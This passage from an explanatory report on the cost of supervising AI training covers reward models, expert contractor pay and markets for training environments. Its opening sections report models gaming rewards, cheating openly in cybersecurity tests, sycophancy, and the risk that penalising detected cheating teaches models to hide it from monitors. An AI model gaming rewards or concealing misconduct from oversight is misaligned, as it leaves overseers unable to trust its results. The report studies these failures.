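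Combining several rewards needs care even when each one is reasonable. Verma mentions a training run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When a model exploits a reward with several parts, Verma advises giving the reward only if the answer is correct. Suppose a search agent's reward has five equal parts, one for the right answer and four for good working habits. An agent with perfect habits and a wrong answer would normally earn 0.8 out of 1, but under this rule it would earn nothing. The rule works only if the check on the answer is sound.

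OpenAI responded to the goblin mentions by retiring the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removing the reward that favoured them and filtering creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often after the personality was retired. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction against goblins to its coding product. The instruction suppresses the habit but doesn't remove it from the model.

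Cheating may be harder to train away. AISI notes that developers have known about it for more than a year and that released models still do it. Penalising the cases a monitor detects also rewards a model for cheating in ways the monitor misses. METR therefore says it could become more worried if future models showed far less misconduct, since they might have learned to hide it. METR is somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, because this suggests OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. One reason it gives is that OpenAI avoids training on the model's written reasoning. Such training would push the model to hide its intentions there.

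### How often it happens

Incidents are poor evidence of how common these failures are. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update doesn't estimate what share of answers were sycophantic. METR's (2026) collection of incidents draws on companies' public documents, their private reports to METR and METR's own tests. A company that monitors its models closely and publishes what it finds will contribute more cases than one that does neither, even if its models behave better.

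AISI's figures are more useful because they include the number of runs. But they come from cybersecurity tests with explicit rules and a hidden target, which may lead to more cheating than ordinary work does. An office worker who asks for a spreadsheet gives the model fewer rules to break, and may have no monitor to catch shortcuts.

The rate during training matters most for what a model learns, and outsiders can't measure it. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to search companies' training data for similar incidents. METR also suggests retraining without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes, which would help show what caused it.

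## Industry records: what human scoring costs

To train Nemotron 3 Super, an open language model, NVIDIA generated about 1.2 million rollouts on tasks from 37 datasets and used 21 verifiers to score them. Suppose people had scored the rollouts instead, at ten minutes each. The work would have taken 12 million minutes, or 200,000 hours, which is 100 person-years of 2,000 hours. If each rollout took an expert an eight-hour day to judge, the total would be 4,800 person-years:

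| Time to judge one rollout | Hours for 1.2 million | Person-years | Cost at $111 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20,000 | 10 | $2.2 million |
| 10 minutes | 200,000 | 100 | $22 million |
| 1 hour | 1.2 million | 600 | $133 million |
| 8 hours | 9.6 million | 4,800 | $1.07 billion |

Mercor, a company that hires experts to train AI models, gives an average rate of $111 an hour on its own site, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish news article published by Dagens PS in September 2026.

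Developers avoid most of this cost by using reward models, as NVIDIA did. Its technical report *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a separate RLHF stage, run after the stages with verifiers, that was meant to improve instruction-following and conversation quality. For the next version, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a single stage that sends each rollout to either a verifier or a reward model.

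Direct human scoring would be slow as well as expensive. The newer model trained with a batch size of 8,192 and 16 rollouts per prompt. If the batch size counts rollouts, scoring one batch at ten minutes per rollout would take about 1,365 hours of human work. Finishing within an hour would take about 1,365 raters working at once, and the developer's chips would sit idle or train on older rollouts during that hour.

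### Hours spent on judging

InstructGPT needed surprisingly little human time. OpenAI hired 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI to rank answers to about 33,000 prompts. The rankings gave Ouyang and colleagues between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons to train on. If each ranking took ten minutes, the work took 5,500 hours, or about three and a half weeks of full-time work per contractor.

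Counting hours understates the delay and waste in buying such judgements. Lambert describes a small contract for preference data that costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over six weeks. Buyers usually throw out more of the early batches than of later ones because the raters and the instructions still need adjusting. Suppliers book mathematicians and programmers weeks ahead, so a developer whose model isn't ready may have to have raters compare answers from a version it no longer trusts. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of this data probably never gets into a finished model.

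Professional work takes much longer to judge than a chatbot's answer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks come from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Each takes an expert about seven hours to complete and results in work such as a slide deck, spreadsheet or design file. Experts in the same occupation compare a model's work with a human professional's without being told which is which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

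For the main results, each model attempted 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about one person-year of work if each comparison was a separate session. Experts sometimes ranked several products together, which would reduce the time needed. At Mercor's average rate, a person-year costs about $220,000. This is affordable for a test, but Nemotron 3 Super's training had about 600 times as many rollouts as the test had comparisons per model.

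Preparing the tasks also took expert time. Each of the 1,320 tasks in the full set went through an average of five human reviews, about 6,600 in all, before any model's work was graded. Patwardhan and colleagues call the benchmark expensive to build and run, and they offer an automatic grader as a cheaper option, though not a full substitute for experts. The grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

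### Current pay and supply

Pay varies widely even within one kind of work. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's daily count, found 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on December 4, 2026. For US residents working in law, medicine or finance, typical advertised rates ran from $24 at one company to $300 at another. In September, Mercor's advertisements offered doctors $110 to $250 and lawyers $60 to $150, while an average AI trainer earned $31. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports a rate of $400 for civil rights attorneys. Some people earn far less than these advertised rates. Dagens PS mentions workers who reported earning about €3 an hour after recruiters had promised €26.

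Mercor says it pays out over $4 million a day. At $111 an hour, this buys about 36,000 hours a day, or 13 million a year. If each of the 1.2 million rollouts in a single training run took a working day to judge, the run would use nearly three-quarters of the hours that Mercor, one of the largest suppliers of experts, buys in a year.

The work still includes plain rating. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* describes a video editor who took a Mercor job, advertised at up to $45 an hour, captioning clips and rating AI-generated videos. Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software, partly because it has caught some of them using AI to critique the models. A developer may therefore be paying human rates for judgements made by a model.

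### From rating answers to building tasks

People now do more of the work before a model makes its first attempt. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that contractors design tasks, write the expected solutions, specify the scoring, and in some cases still grade a model's answers. (Patel here is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis.) A doctor, for example, might write a clinical case and a rubric for scoring the answers.

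Chetan Rane, Scale AI's head of product for agents, said in February 2026 that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from "probably less than a quarter" six months earlier. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, connects this increase to the building of environments, such as imitation banking websites. The figures are the company's own estimates, and "reinforcement learning" could include some RLHF. According to Kourabi and Patel, several laboratories also mostly stopped using Scale after its deal with Meta, so the mix of work might have shifted even if no remaining customer had changed its orders.

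Other suppliers have moved the same way. Surge AI's chief executive reported a significant increase in requests for environments, and Scale AI set up a separate unit to build them, according to TechBriefly's *Scale AI expands into RL environments for AI agents* (2025). Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 firms that specialise in environments. One of them, Bespoke Labs, raised $40 million in July 2026 (Dina, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, 2026).

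The best account of prices comes from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment companies for Epoch AI's newsletter. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a very complex programming task occasionally costs $20,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a good copy of a product like Slack at around $300,000. Buyers pay four to five times as much for exclusive use of an environment.

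These prices make sense because a model attempts each task many times. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume 64 attempts per training run and five runs, which makes 320 attempts. Using their figure and Mercor's average pay, the scores for one task would cost:

| Source of the scores | Cost of 320 scores | Cost per score |
|---|---|---|
| Checker that comes with a $200 task | $200 | $0.63 |
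| Checker that comes with a $2,000 task | $2,000 | $6.25 |
| Expert, ten minutes per attempt | $5,920 | $18.50 |
| Expert, eight hours per attempt | $284,160 | $888 |

Replacing a human judgement with an expensive task saves a modest amount if the judgement is quick and an enormous amount if it is slow. The table excludes the cost of the software copy a task may run on, but hundreds of tasks can share one copy.

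Erdil and colleagues also estimate that the computing for those 320 attempts costs about $2,400, and argue that it would be foolish to spend that much on a $100 task with a poor checker. They run a company that sells expensive tasks, and their estimate uses the price a customer would pay for computing, which is probably more than the developer's cost. They predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, but the prices Barber and Denain heard a few months later were mostly lower.

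### The size of the market

Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, according to a financial document obtained by The Information. A Chinese summary by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, adds that about 91% of this revenue came from AI model developers and that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. In November the company raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), claims in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models improve. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the revenue shows that developers were buying more from his company in 2026.

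Figures for its rivals are less certain. TechBriefly puts Surge's reported 2024 revenue at $1.2 billion, but Kourabi and Patel believed in January 2026 that its annual rate was closer to $1 billion. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* estimates that American data companies sell roughly $500 million worth of data to Chinese laboratories, including some environments.

These costs are small compared with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even if the company had tripled its budget for environments, it would have spent less on them in a year than a third of what it spent on computing and infrastructure in that quarter.

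### Building, checking and replacing

People still have to check that a verifier works, even one that scores a million attempts. NVIDIA advises developers to run a new verifier on 50 to 100 of a model's outputs and compare its scores with their own judgement. At ten minutes per output, checking 100 outputs for each of 21 verifiers would take 350 hours, compared with 200,000 hours to score every rollout by hand. Developers have to repeat some of this work whenever they change a verifier or a model finds a way around it. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in an environment, and one founder said achieving it takes many rounds of revision.

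Several of them also said that management was in shorter supply than experts. Someone has to motivate the contractors, confirm that they aren't pasting in a language model's output, and have a second person check their work. One founder said his company could earn more if it could produce tasks faster at the required quality.

Good tasks also need replacing as models improve. Developers want a model to succeed at a task at least 2 or 3% of the time, so that GRPO has some successes to learn from, and may drop the task once the rate reaches about 70%. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of imitation websites and that developers reuse such software copies for later models, so most of the recurring expense is in writing harder tasks for those copies.

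Harder tasks need people who know more. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for Surge, told Fast Company that he writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then sees the latest ChatGPT solve them in half an hour. Dagens PS, which repeats the story, doesn't say how often this happens. When it does, an expert has spent hours on a task that is useless for training that model.

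A lot of work also hasn't been turned into training tasks yet. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with a government list of 18,797 occupational tasks and finds that the benchmarks cover 924 of them. Mercor sells benchmarks, so it has an interest in finding gaps, and a missing benchmark doesn't prove that developers lack private training tasks. At $2,000 apiece, 100 training tasks for each of the other 17,873 occupational tasks would cost about $3.6 billion, a little over a third of Anthropic's quarterly spending on computing. Developers could afford that, but many of the occupational tasks are physical, and others have no checker at any price.

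### Environments that models build

Models can now do much of the work of building training tasks, most easily where people have already written a way to check the result. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automatic process that began with 450,000 code changes from public projects. A language model worked out how to install each project, and a program then checked that at least one test failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. The process produced 21,336 usable tasks, about 5% of the changes it started with. Another method, SWE-smith, has a model insert bugs into working code and keeps those that break an existing test. Both methods save a great deal of labour, but they depend on tests that programmers wrote years earlier for their own purposes.

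Computer use had no such stock of ready-made tests, but the AI agents in *CUA-Gym* produced 32,112 tasks. At the low price of $200 each, that many tasks would cost $6.4 million. Training on them improved performance on a separate benchmark, so at least some of them were useful. In June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel still called copying applications labour-intensive and hard to scale. By November, ChinaTalk suggested that a developer who waits long enough might as well have GPT-6 Astra make an environment instead of buying one.

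The quality of AI-written tasks is a reason for caution. A researcher told Barber and Denain that everyone has AI write buggy copies of websites, which are useless for training. Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that people still wrote most rubrics. Li and colleagues' agent needed human guidance to invent research tasks that were hard enough. So models have taken over much of the programming, but people still do more of the work of deciding what makes a good legal memo or a worthwhile research question.

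Mercor's spending is weak evidence for the same conclusion. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. Those salaries don't include pay for the experts, who are contractors and receive most of the revenue.

### What money can buy

A developer that needs 200,000 hours of work from people without special training can get them, because a very large number of people can do the work. At the $31 an hour that an average AI trainer earns, those hours would cost $6.2 million in pay. Organising the workers is difficult, but a richer developer can hire more of them.

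Expert hours are harder to buy quickly. Foody says developers want three to four times as many experts as Mercor can supply. Such a shortage partly means that pay is too low, and higher pay does attract people. One doctor told Fast Company he would double his income if he did the work full-time. But training a new specialist takes years, and specialists who work on a model's answers have less time for patients or clients. Developers can also use expert hours more sparingly by having a lawyer write one rubric instead of grading 320 memos.

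Some judgements are beyond any living expert. Suppose a model proposes a treatment unlike any in use, and the ten leading specialists can't tell whether it would work better than the current one. Paying them $4,000 an hour instead of $400 wouldn't help, and neither would hiring a hundred more. A developer could pay for a clinical trial to compare the two treatments, but the result might come years after the training run had ended.

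When a model fails every attempt at a task, buyers can't tell whether the task is very hard or broken. One founder told Barber and Denain that buyers want another person to solve it without seeing the answer. A task that no person can solve would fail this test and look broken, unless it came with a checker, such as a proof assistant, that doesn't need anyone to know the solution.
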